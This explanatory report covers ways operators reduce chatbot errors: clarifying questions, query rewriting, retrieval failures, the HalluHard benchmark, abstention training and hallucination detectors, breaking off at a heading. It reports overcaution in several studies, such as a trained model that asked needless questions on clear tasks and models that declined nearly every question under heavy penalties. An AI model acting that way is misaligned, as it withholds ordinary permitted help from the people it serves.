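An operator can't rely on getting the same judgment by writing the cost of a question into the prompt. On a different set of questions, Berant and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash how much each clarifying question would cost. It asked for clarification on 24% of questions when asking had no cost and on 50% when it had a high cost, though it should have asked less. Gemini 3 Flash did ask less, dropping from 34% to 22%. Both models are now old, but a concrete rule is probably still safer than a stated cost. For the shop, the rule could be to give both return periods whenever the customer hasn't said where they bought the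 item.

Rewriting a question without showing the customer is easiest to defend when the missing detail is already available. If a customer mentions a Kestrel K2 and then asks "Can I return it?", the software can replace "it" with the kettle's name. If the customer is logged in, it can add the delivery date from the order. In both cases it copies a fact instead of guessing one. When it has to guess, it should show the customer the rewritten question so they can see what it assumed.

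### HalluciBot and other rewriting systems

HalluciBot, developed at JPMorgan, estimates how risky a question is before any chatbot answers it. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, began with 369,837 questions from 13 test datasets. GPT-3.5 reworded each question in five ways, aiming to keep the meaning, and then answered each of the six versions once. A question's estimated hallucination rate was the share of its six answers that were wrong, and the question counted as risky if even one was wrong.

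The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a small model that can sort text into classes, to predict this label from the original question and the type of task. HalluciBot reads the question once and gives a probability without needing to see an answer. This takes much less computation than having a chatbot answer six versions of it.

When GPT-3.5 was asked each question six times in the same wording, it got all six answers right on 56.4% of questions. With six different wordings, this fell to 44.3%. Its most common answer was right on 68.7% of questions with the same wording and 67.4% with different wordings, so rewording mostly made its answers less consistent.

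HalluciBot's predictions were only moderately good. It classified 69.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with the 59% that a program would have got right by calling every question risky. At the chosen threshold, HalluciBot caught 83% of the risky questions, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about half of the safe ones. A shop that used it to decide when to ask for clarification would therefore ask many needless questions.

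The label also fails to separate bad wording from hard subjects. GPT-3.5 got all six versions wrong for a fifth of the training questions. Some may have been too vague in every version, but in many cases the model probably lacked the fact.

The best-known result is 95.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions after rewriting, but a question counted as correct if any of five attempts was right. Random guessing among four options would score about 76% by that standard (1 − 0.75⁵). Rewriting without HalluciBot's guidance scored 92.9%, so the guidance added at most 2.8 points, and one guided method did worse, at 90.2%. The comparison doesn't include the original wording, so we can't tell how much rewriting itself helped.

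The larger gains come from HalluciBot's own ratings. After one unguided rewrite, it rated 14.8% of the risky questions as safe. This rose to 30.2% when its feedback guided the rewrite and to 50.6% when the software generated several versions and kept the best-rated one. But choosing the version rated safest will reduce the number of questions rated risky whether or not the answers improve. By the same ratings, giving the model a passage to answer from would make 60% of 948 risky open-ended questions safe, compared with 9.7% for rewriting alone.

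Cho and colleagues, two of whom had worked on HalluciBot, later measured accuracy directly with GPT-4o. They tried five kinds of rewriting on questions from the same 13 datasets.

| Rewriting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.1% |
| Paraphrase | 68.2% |
| Simplify | 68.2% |
| Resolve vague references | 66.1% |
| Define technical terms | 65.8% |
| Add detail | 61.9% |
| Choose the kind for each question | 76.6% |

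No single kind of rewriting helped noticeably, and adding detail lowered accuracy, from 71.7% to 56.1% on questions about everyday physical tasks. The rewriter had little besides the question to work from, so some of the added details were probably guesses.

The last row comes from their system, QueryBandits, which learns by trial and error. It records which of 17 linguistic features a question has, tries a rewrite, scores the answer and learns which rewrite suits which features. It gained 8.5 points, but on questions selected to be sensitive to wording. GPT-4o had answered each original question correctly and had failed on one to three of five rewordings. In early runs with the original wording, the system mostly learned to leave questions unchanged, and rewriting rarely helped. It also needs reference answers to learn from, which a shop doesn't have for new customer questions.

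### Training models to ask

With only a prompt to guide them, small models are bad at deciding when to ask for clarification. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables. One question was about "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. With one prompt, the model asked for clarification every time. With another that let it choose, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

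They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o playing a user who knew what the question meant. One reward taught the model when to ask. It gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question and lost 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear one. A second reward taught it what to ask:

gain = ln P(right answer, with the user's reply) − ln P(right answer, without it)

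P is the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer. If learning the year raises P from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10. The researchers multiplied the gain by 0.3, so this question scores about 0.33 points. If the reply doesn't change P, the question scores 0.

After training, the model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Its F1 was 79.5%, compared with 58.1% for a version that had only learned from examples and never asked. But only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 60% of its requests would be unnecessary.

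In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) used a checklist of the details missing from each question. Their model, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking about something not on the list. It earned 0.8 for asking about some missing details and 1 for asking about all of them. Accuracy on incomplete questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%.

Some of that improvement probably did not come from asking clarifying questions. The incomplete questions came from four standard tests, and the model's average accuracy on the complete versions also rose, from about 56% to 74%. The training also seems to have made the model overcautious. On a separate set of clear tasks, it responded without asking 62.5% of the time, down from 100%. That may be only 5 of 8 tasks, since every percentage reported for that measure is a multiple of one eighth.

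Training a model on examples of clarifying questions can also lead it to ask bad ones. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained this way for software tasks asked about details already in the task description and reused generic questions. The paper then used reinforcement learning to try to correct both problems.

Most of this work relies on simulated users, who know what they want and answer patiently. Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their trained model, based on Qwen3-8B, with real people. In the picture task, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained model and 4.9 from the untrained one. With the trained model, they finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and the final images were closer to the originals. Its questions were longer, though, so participants read and wrote more in total, 267 words compared with 195.

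Both models kept asking until the participant stopped, so the experiment shows that training improved the questions but doesn't test the decision to ask. In simulations where the trained models could decide when to stop, they tended to stop too early, and the share of missing details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. The task also did not involve factual accuracy.

These are all small models, and few operators will train their own. The newest commercial models may not need this training, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol handled the missing detail every time in the mutual fund study. Operators can still use these studies' scoring method, with separate rates for how often a chatbot asks for clarification on ambiguous questions and on clear ones. With a single rate, they could miss a chatbot that asks often but about the wrong things.

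### When better wording doesn't help

Rewriting a question can replace the user's meaning with a guess, as when a model turned "the championship" into the English Premier League. If the shop's software rewrites every question as though the kettle was bought on the website, the model may answer the rewritten question correctly and still give a store customer the wrong deadline. A grader who sees only the rewritten question will miss the error. The operator should keep both versions in the log and grade the answer against the customer's words. In an audit, such an error counts against the operator as well as the user, because the rewriting software is part of the operator's system.

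Clarification also can't supply a fact that the model lacks. Berant and colleagues repeated their comparison with general knowledge questions that Gemma had to answer from memory. Always asking a clarifying question first raised its F1 on ambiguous questions by only 2 points, from 14.3% to 16.3%, compared with about 10 points when it had a document. Learning whether the user means the men's or the women's basketball team helps little if the model doesn't know how many championships either team has won.

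A clarifying question may make a wrong answer more convincing. In the experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered clarifying questions were more satisfied and felt less need to check the result. They rated the responses only slightly more useful (5.6 compared with 5.4), a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot that asks for a kettle's model and delivery date appears to be looking up the rule. If the shop never gave the chatbot a rule for used kettles, the chatbot should say so before asking for details.

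## Giving the chatbot sources to answer from

The owner of a Kestrel K2 kettle can ask a clear question about returning it and still get an invented answer, because the shop's current returns policy probably wasn't in the model's training data. Retrieval searches for the policy and gives the text to the model, which can then read the rule instead of recalling it. Reading is usually easier. But the search can fail, and the answer that results often still looks good and includes a link.

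### From the question to a cited answer

Before any customer asks a question, software splits the shop's help pages into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, so that it can later pick out the useful ones. The split can cause errors. For example, one passage might end with "You can return online orders within 30 days" and the next might begin with "We do not take back used kitchen appliances." If the search finds only the first passage, a customer asking about a used kitchen appliance gets a wrong answer with a citation to a real help page.

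When a question comes in, the software turns it into a search. It can look for matching words, or it can use an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare a question q with a passage d is:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

To get q · d, the software multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other and adds the results. |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared numbers, and |d| is calculated the same way from d. Texts with nearly the same meaning should score close to 1.

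The software then ranks the passages and keeps the best few, which in this hypothetical example is three. A vague question causes most of its problems at this step.

| Passage | "Can I send it back?" | "Can I return a used kettle I bought on your UK website?" |
|---|---|---|
| Store returns | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Repairs under warranty | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Returning a gift | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Online returns | 0.68 | 0.85 |

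With the vague question, the passage on online returns comes fourth, so the model never receives it. The customer is likely to get the 14-day rule for store purchases. Searching again may not help. *Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 paper on searching across many documents, found that when the first search for a reworded question failed, later attempts were also very likely to fail.

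Next, the software adds the chosen passages to the model's input, leaving some out if there isn't room for all of them. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls it a "packing failure" when the evidence is missing from that input. The customer can't tell a packing failure from a failed search.

Finally, the model writes an answer with citations. In many systems it produces the citations the same way as the rest of the text, so it can cite the wrong passage for a claim.

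### Four failures and their checks

A wrong answer from a retrieval chatbot usually has one of four causes, and each needs a different check.

| Failure | What the customer might see | How staff can check |
|---|---|---|
| The right document is missing | An invented rule for used kettles | Search the collection by hand |
| The search fetches the wrong passage | The 14-day store rule | Read what the model received, then paste in the right passage and ask again |
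| The source is false or outdated | "60 days", copied accurately from an old policy | Compare the passage with the policy now in force |
| The model misstates a correct source | "30 days from the order", when the page has 30 days from delivery | Compare each claim with the passage it cites |

Citations help customers catch some of these errors much more than others. A customer who follows the link can notice that the 30 days run from delivery. But if the page is outdated, it will contain the same error and make the chatbot's answer look correct.

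Studies of research systems suggest that operators should check the search first. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) sorted 200 errors from four sets of quiz-style questions. The search failed in 32.5% of them, and in 31.0% the model received the correct evidence but still answered wrongly. In one kind of mistake, the model gave a single year when the question asked for a decade. Of the 50 failures that *Hierarchical Abstract Tree* examined by hand, 29 came from the model guessing or being misled after an incomplete search.

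*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) breaks the failures down further. It found that 30.9% arose when the model wrote the answer, and the other 69% or so arose in the search or in the step that assembles the passages. Documents at the wrong level of detail accounted for 11.4% of failures, documents on the right topic without the needed fact for 9.4%, contradictory documents for 7.8% and outdated ones for 7.4%. In another 8.1%, the model answered from memory instead of using the documents.

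These shares depend on the documents as much as on the software. Standard quiz datasets come with fixed document collections, so outdated sources should cause few errors there. A shop's chatbot will make many more of these errors if the shop changes its returns policy every January and forgets to delete the old page.

Fetching more passages makes the right one more likely to be included, but the extra text may also make the right evidence harder to pick out. That could explain why *A Systems-Level Analysis* found that better retrieval did not always lead to better answers. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) looked inside models for the reason. It found that models drew on evidence more widely when they answered correctly, with the question guiding which evidence they used, while in wrong answers the processing was shallower and the retrieved text dominated. When the retrieved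 text dominates, a model might take "14 days" from a passage about returns and miss that the passage covers only store purchases.

Small models can answer wrongly even when the source contains the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave models passages that contained the answer. On questions it could not answer from memory, a model with 7 billion parameters was right 14.6% of the time, or about 21% with more lenient grading. In 61% of its failures, its answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage. An operator who picks a small model to save money should run this test before paying for better search.

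### HalluHard and the 30% figure

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) found that even the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a hallucination rate of 30.2% with web search turned on. That rate is mostly a percentage of claims, and the researchers made the test hard on purpose. A Taiwanese news commentary, *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (Chang, 2026), cites the figure.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assault. The model has to decide whether the court can admit a witness's testimony that, the night before the crime, the mechanic mentioned a plan to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

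To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each subject except programming and checked up to five claims per reply. An AI judge looked for each cited source, opened the full text, including PDFs, and checked whether the reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. In one example, a model described the SimpleQA benchmark as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists, but the benchmark requires answers that don't change over time.

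Programming replies rarely cite sources, so the judge looked for software packages and functions that don't exist, and counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained even one. The table gives the rates with and without web search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
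| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average, but Opus did slightly worse on programming with search than without it, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions. The programming rate counts replies and the others count claims, so the average combines two units. Without programming, the averages with search are 30.6% for Opus and 45.7% for GPT-5.2.

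Search was much better at fixing references than at fixing what the models wrote about them. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Subtracting the lower figures from the totals in the table leaves about 23% of Opus's claims and 46% of GPT-5.2's, where the reference was correct but the source didn't support the claim. A reader who checked only whether the paper existed would have missed all of these errors.

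Part of the problem was that the models could not directly open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedia-like pages, which may explain some of the gap between them. Still, a chatbot shouldn't make detailed claims about a paper it couldn't open.

Errors also carried over between turns, with 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappearing in later ones. Hallucination rates rose over the conversation in the subjects that required citations. The model's earlier mistakes become part of the text it answers from, so a user who catches a false citation may do better to start a new conversation.

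The 30% figure is a poor guide to everyday questions. On easier tests about well-documented subjects, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of about 1% for GPT-5 with web browsing. HalluHard's questions concern details that seldom appear online, and a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. The judge is also imperfect. Its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of two human checkers 87.9% of the time, in a comparison that covered only ten replies with about 120 claims. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

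Newer models seem better at one part of this task, noticing that a fact is absent. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked models for a figure that a long document did not contain. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result isn't directly comparable. The test doesn't measure how often models misreport facts that the document does contain, which was the larger problem in HalluHard.

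### Choosing from a list instead of recalling

Models invent almost no references when they have a list to choose from. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. For each task, the models received the titles and abstracts of 30 real papers and had to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them. Over 120 such tasks, no model averaged more than 1.2% invented references.

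This is easier than open recall because the model only has to copy a title in front of it. Without the list, it has to rebuild the title from what it retained in training, which for an obscure paper may be just enough to make several titles look plausible. Consistent with this explanation, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to decline questions about completely fictitious papers than about real but little-known ones. They suggest that a real paper leaves traces in the training data, which encourage a guess.

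A list also makes references easy to check. Software can compare each one with the 30 records and delete any that don't match, as Alemohammad and colleagues did before their main analysis. When a chatbot cites papers from memory, someone has to search the published literature, and failing to find a paper doesn't quite prove that it doesn't exist.

The 1.2% covers only whether a reference is real. A review can still misdescribe a real paper. It can also cite papers too selectively, which was the study's main subject. The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if papers were chosen at random. Models from different companies favored much the same papers, while eight human experts who saw the same lists showed no such pattern. Operators can't assume that a summary of many documents is balanced because its citations are correct,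 or that adding a second company's model will fix an imbalance.

### Legal, medical and search chatbots in use

Chang writes in a commentary that 17% to 34% of the output from specialized legal AI tools is wrong. He names no study for this range, but it matches the results of tests that Magesh and colleagues at Stanford ran in 2024 on research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Those products produced made-up information even though they searched large legal databases. The tests are two years old, so the range is a poor estimate of how the current versions perform.

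HalluHard takes most of its legal questions from the same Stanford study, and general models with web search had hallucination rates of 33.0% and 35.6% on them. These rates are close to the Stanford study's partly by coincidence, because HalluHard counts claims and the Stanford study counted answers. Both sets of results suggest that a chatbot's access to legal sources doesn't remove the need to read the cited case.

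HalluHard's medical figures of 29.2% and 48.8% come from general-purpose models searching the open web. A hospital chatbot with a small set of current guidelines could do much better, since the right document would be easier to find. It would still need its own test, because some of the errors in HalluHard came from models misreporting sources they had found.

Public search assistants show several of these failures. In the Munich case, Google's search fetched a page about the wrong company and the model then misreported it. The outdated figures that Full Fact found are consistent with an old source. Chatbots also repeated false claims that Full Fact had already corrected, so either the search didn't find the correction or the model didn't use it.

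Consultants' reports have similar problems. According to Chang, the company GPTZero checked 45 citations in a KPMG report on AI agents and found that only 5 pointed correctly to their source. The others were misleading, partly invented or too vague to verify, and KPMG withdrew the report. It is unclear whether the writers used a chatbot with retrieval, but checking only whether each source existed would have missed many of the faults.

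### Choices for the operator

The operator first has to decide where the chatbot may search. With a closed collection, such as the shop's own help pages, staff can correct every source and can tell exactly what is missing, but they have to replace documents whenever a policy changes. The open web covers far more questions, but it includes satire, old prices and other shops' policies. A closed collection is usually the better choice for a shop, a library or a public body. A general research assistant needs the web, though the operator can limit it to sites that staff have approved.

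A model given a closed collection of documents can still answer from memory, and nobody notices when the answer happens to be right. One test is to change a harmless detail in a private copy of a document, such as a return period from 30 days to 37, and ask about it. If the chatbot answers "30 days", it isn't using the document.

The chatbot can be required to quote the sentence that supports each important claim. Ordinary software then looks for that exact sentence in the retrieved passage and withholds the answer if it isn't there. This catches invented rules and altered numbers with almost no extra work. Someone still has to read the source to catch an accurate quotation from an outdated page, or a real sentence that doesn't support the claim beside it.

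Automatic tools can do some of that reading, but they miss a lot. *The Deterministic Horizon* tested RAGAS, a tool that scores how well the retrieved text supports an answer, on 400 answers that experts had confirmed were unfaithful to their sources. RAGAS flagged 36.8% of them. Answers from the model's own memory made up 38% of those it missed. A different passing score would change these numbers, so an operator should set that score using answers that staff have already checked.

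A tool may also do badly because it reads too little of the source. An older judge that reads only search-result snippets agreed with Fan and colleagues' human checkers on 81.8% of the verdicts about content, compared with 87.9% for the one that opened the full text. The difference is small, given the size of the sample, but the explanation is plausible, because a condition such as "excluding used appliances" can easily be in a part of the page that the snippet leaves out.

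Finally, the operator has to decide what the chatbot should do when the search finds nothing relevant. Without an instruction, many models make up an answer. In a September 2026 test, *Calling the AI bluff*, the online marketplace Earn Honest Dollar asked 16 models to extract details from web pages that didn't contain them. Each page had a decoy, such as an old price marked "Was $493.00" where the current price was missing. The models invented a value 70.7% of the time. When the prompt told them to leave missing fields empty and not to guess, the rate fell to 20.2%.

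The effect varied between models. Out of 36 values, the number Gemini 3.8 Flash invented fell from 14 to 1, while the number Solar Pro 4 invented fell from 35 to 19. Each model ran only once, so the exact ranking of the models means little, but the overall drop is too large to be luck. These rates cover only pages where the detail was missing, so an operator who adds the instruction should also test pages that contain the answer, in case the chatbot starts leaving out facts it could have found.

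The shop could instruct the chatbot to reply that the help pages have no rule for used kettles, link to the general returns policy and offer to pass the question to staff. The shop should also keep a list of the questions that get this reply, because each one may point to a missing help page.

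## Getting the model to abstain, and checking its answers

Even when a customer asks a clear question and the search finds the right help page, the model can misread the page or fill a gap from memory. The operator can get the model to decline when it is likely to be wrong, or check the answer before the customer acts on it. Both methods will block some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

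### Stating the price of a mistake

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions include a confidence threshold, t, which is how sure a model has to be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats "I don't know" when the expected score is above zero. Multiplying that inequality by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t. For a model that is 60% sure, the scores are as follows.

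| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 |

The September 2025 version of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would have a higher expected score than abstaining at any confidence above two thirds.

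Some human exams already work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because developers otherwise have to guess how cautious a model should be. With a stated threshold, the same model can abstain more often on some tests than on others.

That only works if models respond to the instruction, and in 2025 they mostly didn't. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, then gave them school arithmetic, medical and graduate science questions. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets 10% wrong averages about −9 points per question, and a model that declines every question gets 0. The four reasoning models that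 Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 were also too willing to answer.

Telling a model not to guess seems to work better when the information is visibly missing from its input. This worked well in the online marketplace's test, where the detail was absent from the page. It is probably harder for a model to assess whether its own memory or calculation is reliable. An operator can easily add a threshold to the system prompt, but should measure whether it changes anything.

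### Training models to decline

Changing the rewards in training has a larger effect. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two reward schemes for reinforcement learning. One rewarded only right answers and treated "I don't know" like a wrong one, and the model soon stopped declining almost entirely. The other gave 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, and the model kept declining some questions. This is more direct evidence than leaderboards can provide that right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess.

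Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on difficult mathematics problems, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost the amount in the first column.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
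| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The mild penalty is a good tradeoff because it removed nearly half of the errors and only about one percentage point of right answers. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 points of errors but also about 25 points of right answers, or about seven right answers for every error avoided. The higher penalty is worth using only where one wrong answer does more harm than seven right answers do good.

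Too large a penalty can make the model decline everything, as a penalty of 20 did in the same researchers' experiments with logic puzzles.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain how this can happen even with moderate rewards. Once a model declines nearly every question, it almost never tries one, so training has hardly any successful attempts to reinforce. Their method instead maximizes, for each question:

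(1 − c) × ln P(right) + c × ln(1 − P(wrong))

The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. If the model stops answering, P(right) approaches zero and log P(right) falls without limit, which pushes the model to answer again. In one comparison at c = 0.4, a standard method produced a model that always declined, while the paper's method produced one that got 21% of the training questions right and declined 58%.

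Their best-known result comes from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. The most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. But the model was already weak at these problems, getting at most 20.9% right before the change. Most of the improvement came from declining problems it couldn't solve, and it must have declined more than 70% of the questions. That is useful, but at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong.

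Arora and colleagues trained a single model to handle all levels of caution by adding a sentence to each question, such as an instruction to be careful and avoid guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues similarly stated the penalty in the prompt, but this changed the share of declined questions by only 8 points, compared with 34 points between separately trained models. It isn't clear whether the training method or the wording explains the difference.

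There is some evidence that the caution carries over to other subjects. Arora and colleagues' mathematics-trained model, at its most cautious setting, scored 0.677 on a test of unanswerable and underspecified questions in subjects including history and medicine. An ordinary chat model of the same size scored 0.590. The score, F1, combines the share of questions calling for a refusal that the model refused with the share of its refusals that were justified.

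Another approach trains the model to state its confidence, so that the operator can choose a cutoff later. In RLCR, a method that both teams used for comparison, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

correct − (correct − q)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model with a 70% chance of being right outputs a confidence of 0.7, it loses 0.21 on average from the squared term. If it outputs 1.0, it loses 0.30 on average, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its score. Both teams found that their own method did better than RLCR with a cutoff when errors were heavily penalized, but neither comparison was independent. RLCR is still more practical in one respect, because changing the cutoff requires no new training.

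All these experiments used small models, mostly on problems whose answers software can check. Most operators won't train a model themselves, but they can choose one that already declines readily, as the Gemini 4 models do, and decide what happens after it declines.

An operator can pass declined questions to a bolder model, but this brings back many of the errors. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged five of their mathematics models from most to least cautious and took the first answer that any of them gave. The chain got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong. Without the last and boldest model, it got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and declined 4.6%. A customer who repeats a question until the chatbot answers may have a similar effect, so the operator should count repeated questions when it measures errors.

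### Comparing several answers to one question

When a model answers instead of abstaining, the operator can look for signs that it was guessing, such as answers that change from one try to the next. According to *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), SelfCheckGPT, a well-known detector, asks the question several more times and calculates what share of the new answers contradict the original.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it to longer texts in *Nature* in 2024. Suppose the shop's chatbot has no document about the Kestrel K2's guarantee, and the software asks it five times how long the guarantee lasts. It answers:

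- "Two years."
- "24 months."
- "It has a two-year guarantee."
- "One year."
- "Five years."

A small language model then compares the answers in pairs. In the procedure that *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) follows, two answers belong to the same group only if each implies the other. The first three answers form one group, and the other two stand alone. The groups hold 60%, 20% and 20% of the answers, so the entropy is:

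−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95

If all five answers had agreed, the score would have been 0, and if all five had differed, it would have been ln 5, or about 1.61. A score of 0.95 is therefore a reason to check. This version counts answers, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) does. Others give more weight to answers to which the model assigns a higher probability.

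The method needs no reference answer and no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation needed for each question. It also misses every error the model repeats. If a model gives the same false answer five times, such as that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years, the entropy is zero. A high score also doesn't always mean an error, since five different answers to "Who played Annie?" could include several right ones.

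Kim and colleagues separated errors that some rewording of the question corrected from persistent errors, which no rewording corrected. Detectors that compare answers worked better on the first kind. When the researchers added a prompt that invited two small models to say "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of all failures, and admitted uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. These figures overstate the change, because a question left the persistent group if a model admitted doubt on even one version of it. Seven detectors that rely on uncertainty still missed, on average, half of the errors that remained.

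### Reading the model's internal activations

In Kim and colleagues' tests, signals from inside the model worked better on persistent errors. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the text is false. It adds almost no delay because the model computes the activations anyway.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. To get training examples, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each name, date and citation in thousands of answers and mark the ones it couldn't support. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90 (where 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy.

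The probe caught about 70% of the invented items at a setting that also flagged 10% of the correct ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 names, dates and citations in a chatbot's answers are invented. The probe would catch about 35 of them but also flag 95 of the 950 correct ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer as soon as a word looked doubtful. On SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but cutting errors meaningfully also removed about half of the right answers. They call this impractical.

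The labels were imperfect too. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, their labeling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged items as errors. The researchers used such labels both to train the probe and to score it.

An operator that rents a commercial model usually can't read its activations. It could instead run the finished answer through an open model that has a probe, because probes in these experiments worked nearly as well on other models' text. But they did worse on text from larger models, probably because a small model can't recognize some facts that a larger one has retained. This seriously limits the use of small models to check leading ones.

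### How standard scoring flattered detectors

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer in the same order, and counted any answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination. This method penalizes long answers. If the reference is "Paris", a correct three-sentence answer shares only one word with it, so it scores low.

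*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored the same detectors again, with GPT-4o mini judging whether each answer was correct. One detector, perplexity, measures how improbable a model's words are under the probabilities the model itself assigns. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one set of answers, a drop of 31%. The paper reports the drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score instead of the starting score.

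Some scores fell more than others. Semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729 on the same answers, but its average score on answers from a Llama model hardly changed. Wrong answers also tended to be longer than right ones, so the average length of a model's answers was a decent detector. On answers from a Mistral model, it scored 0.713, close to the 0.732 for semantic entropy. Some complex detectors may therefore be measuring little more than answer length.

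The paper's case against ROUGE is convincing, though its comparison with human graders probably exaggerates the gap, because the 200 human-graded answers were chosen to include many on which ROUGE and the AI judge disagreed. The new scoring also counted refusals such as "I don't know" as hallucinations, so it still rewarded detectors for flagging them. *CHORD* (2026), a later paper on detection, accepts the criticism of ROUGE and has its judge label abstentions separately before reducing the labels to two classes.

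Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a different flaw. Four of the six datasets they examined put both the correct and the false answer into the model's input. On one of these four, a simple comparison of wording scored 0.98 without access to the model. On the other two datasets, where models wrote their answers freely, most of the 22 detectors did little better than chance, although two probes trained on labeled examples reached 0.91 on one of them.

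On the other dataset, RAGTruth, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57. RAGTruth consists of answers that models wrote from retrieved passages, as a shop's chatbot does. The researchers used only 500 of these answers, so they could have missed a weak effect. Still, an operator with a retrieval chatbot shouldn't count on activations to find its errors, and can instead compare each answer with the retrieved passage.

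### A second model as checker

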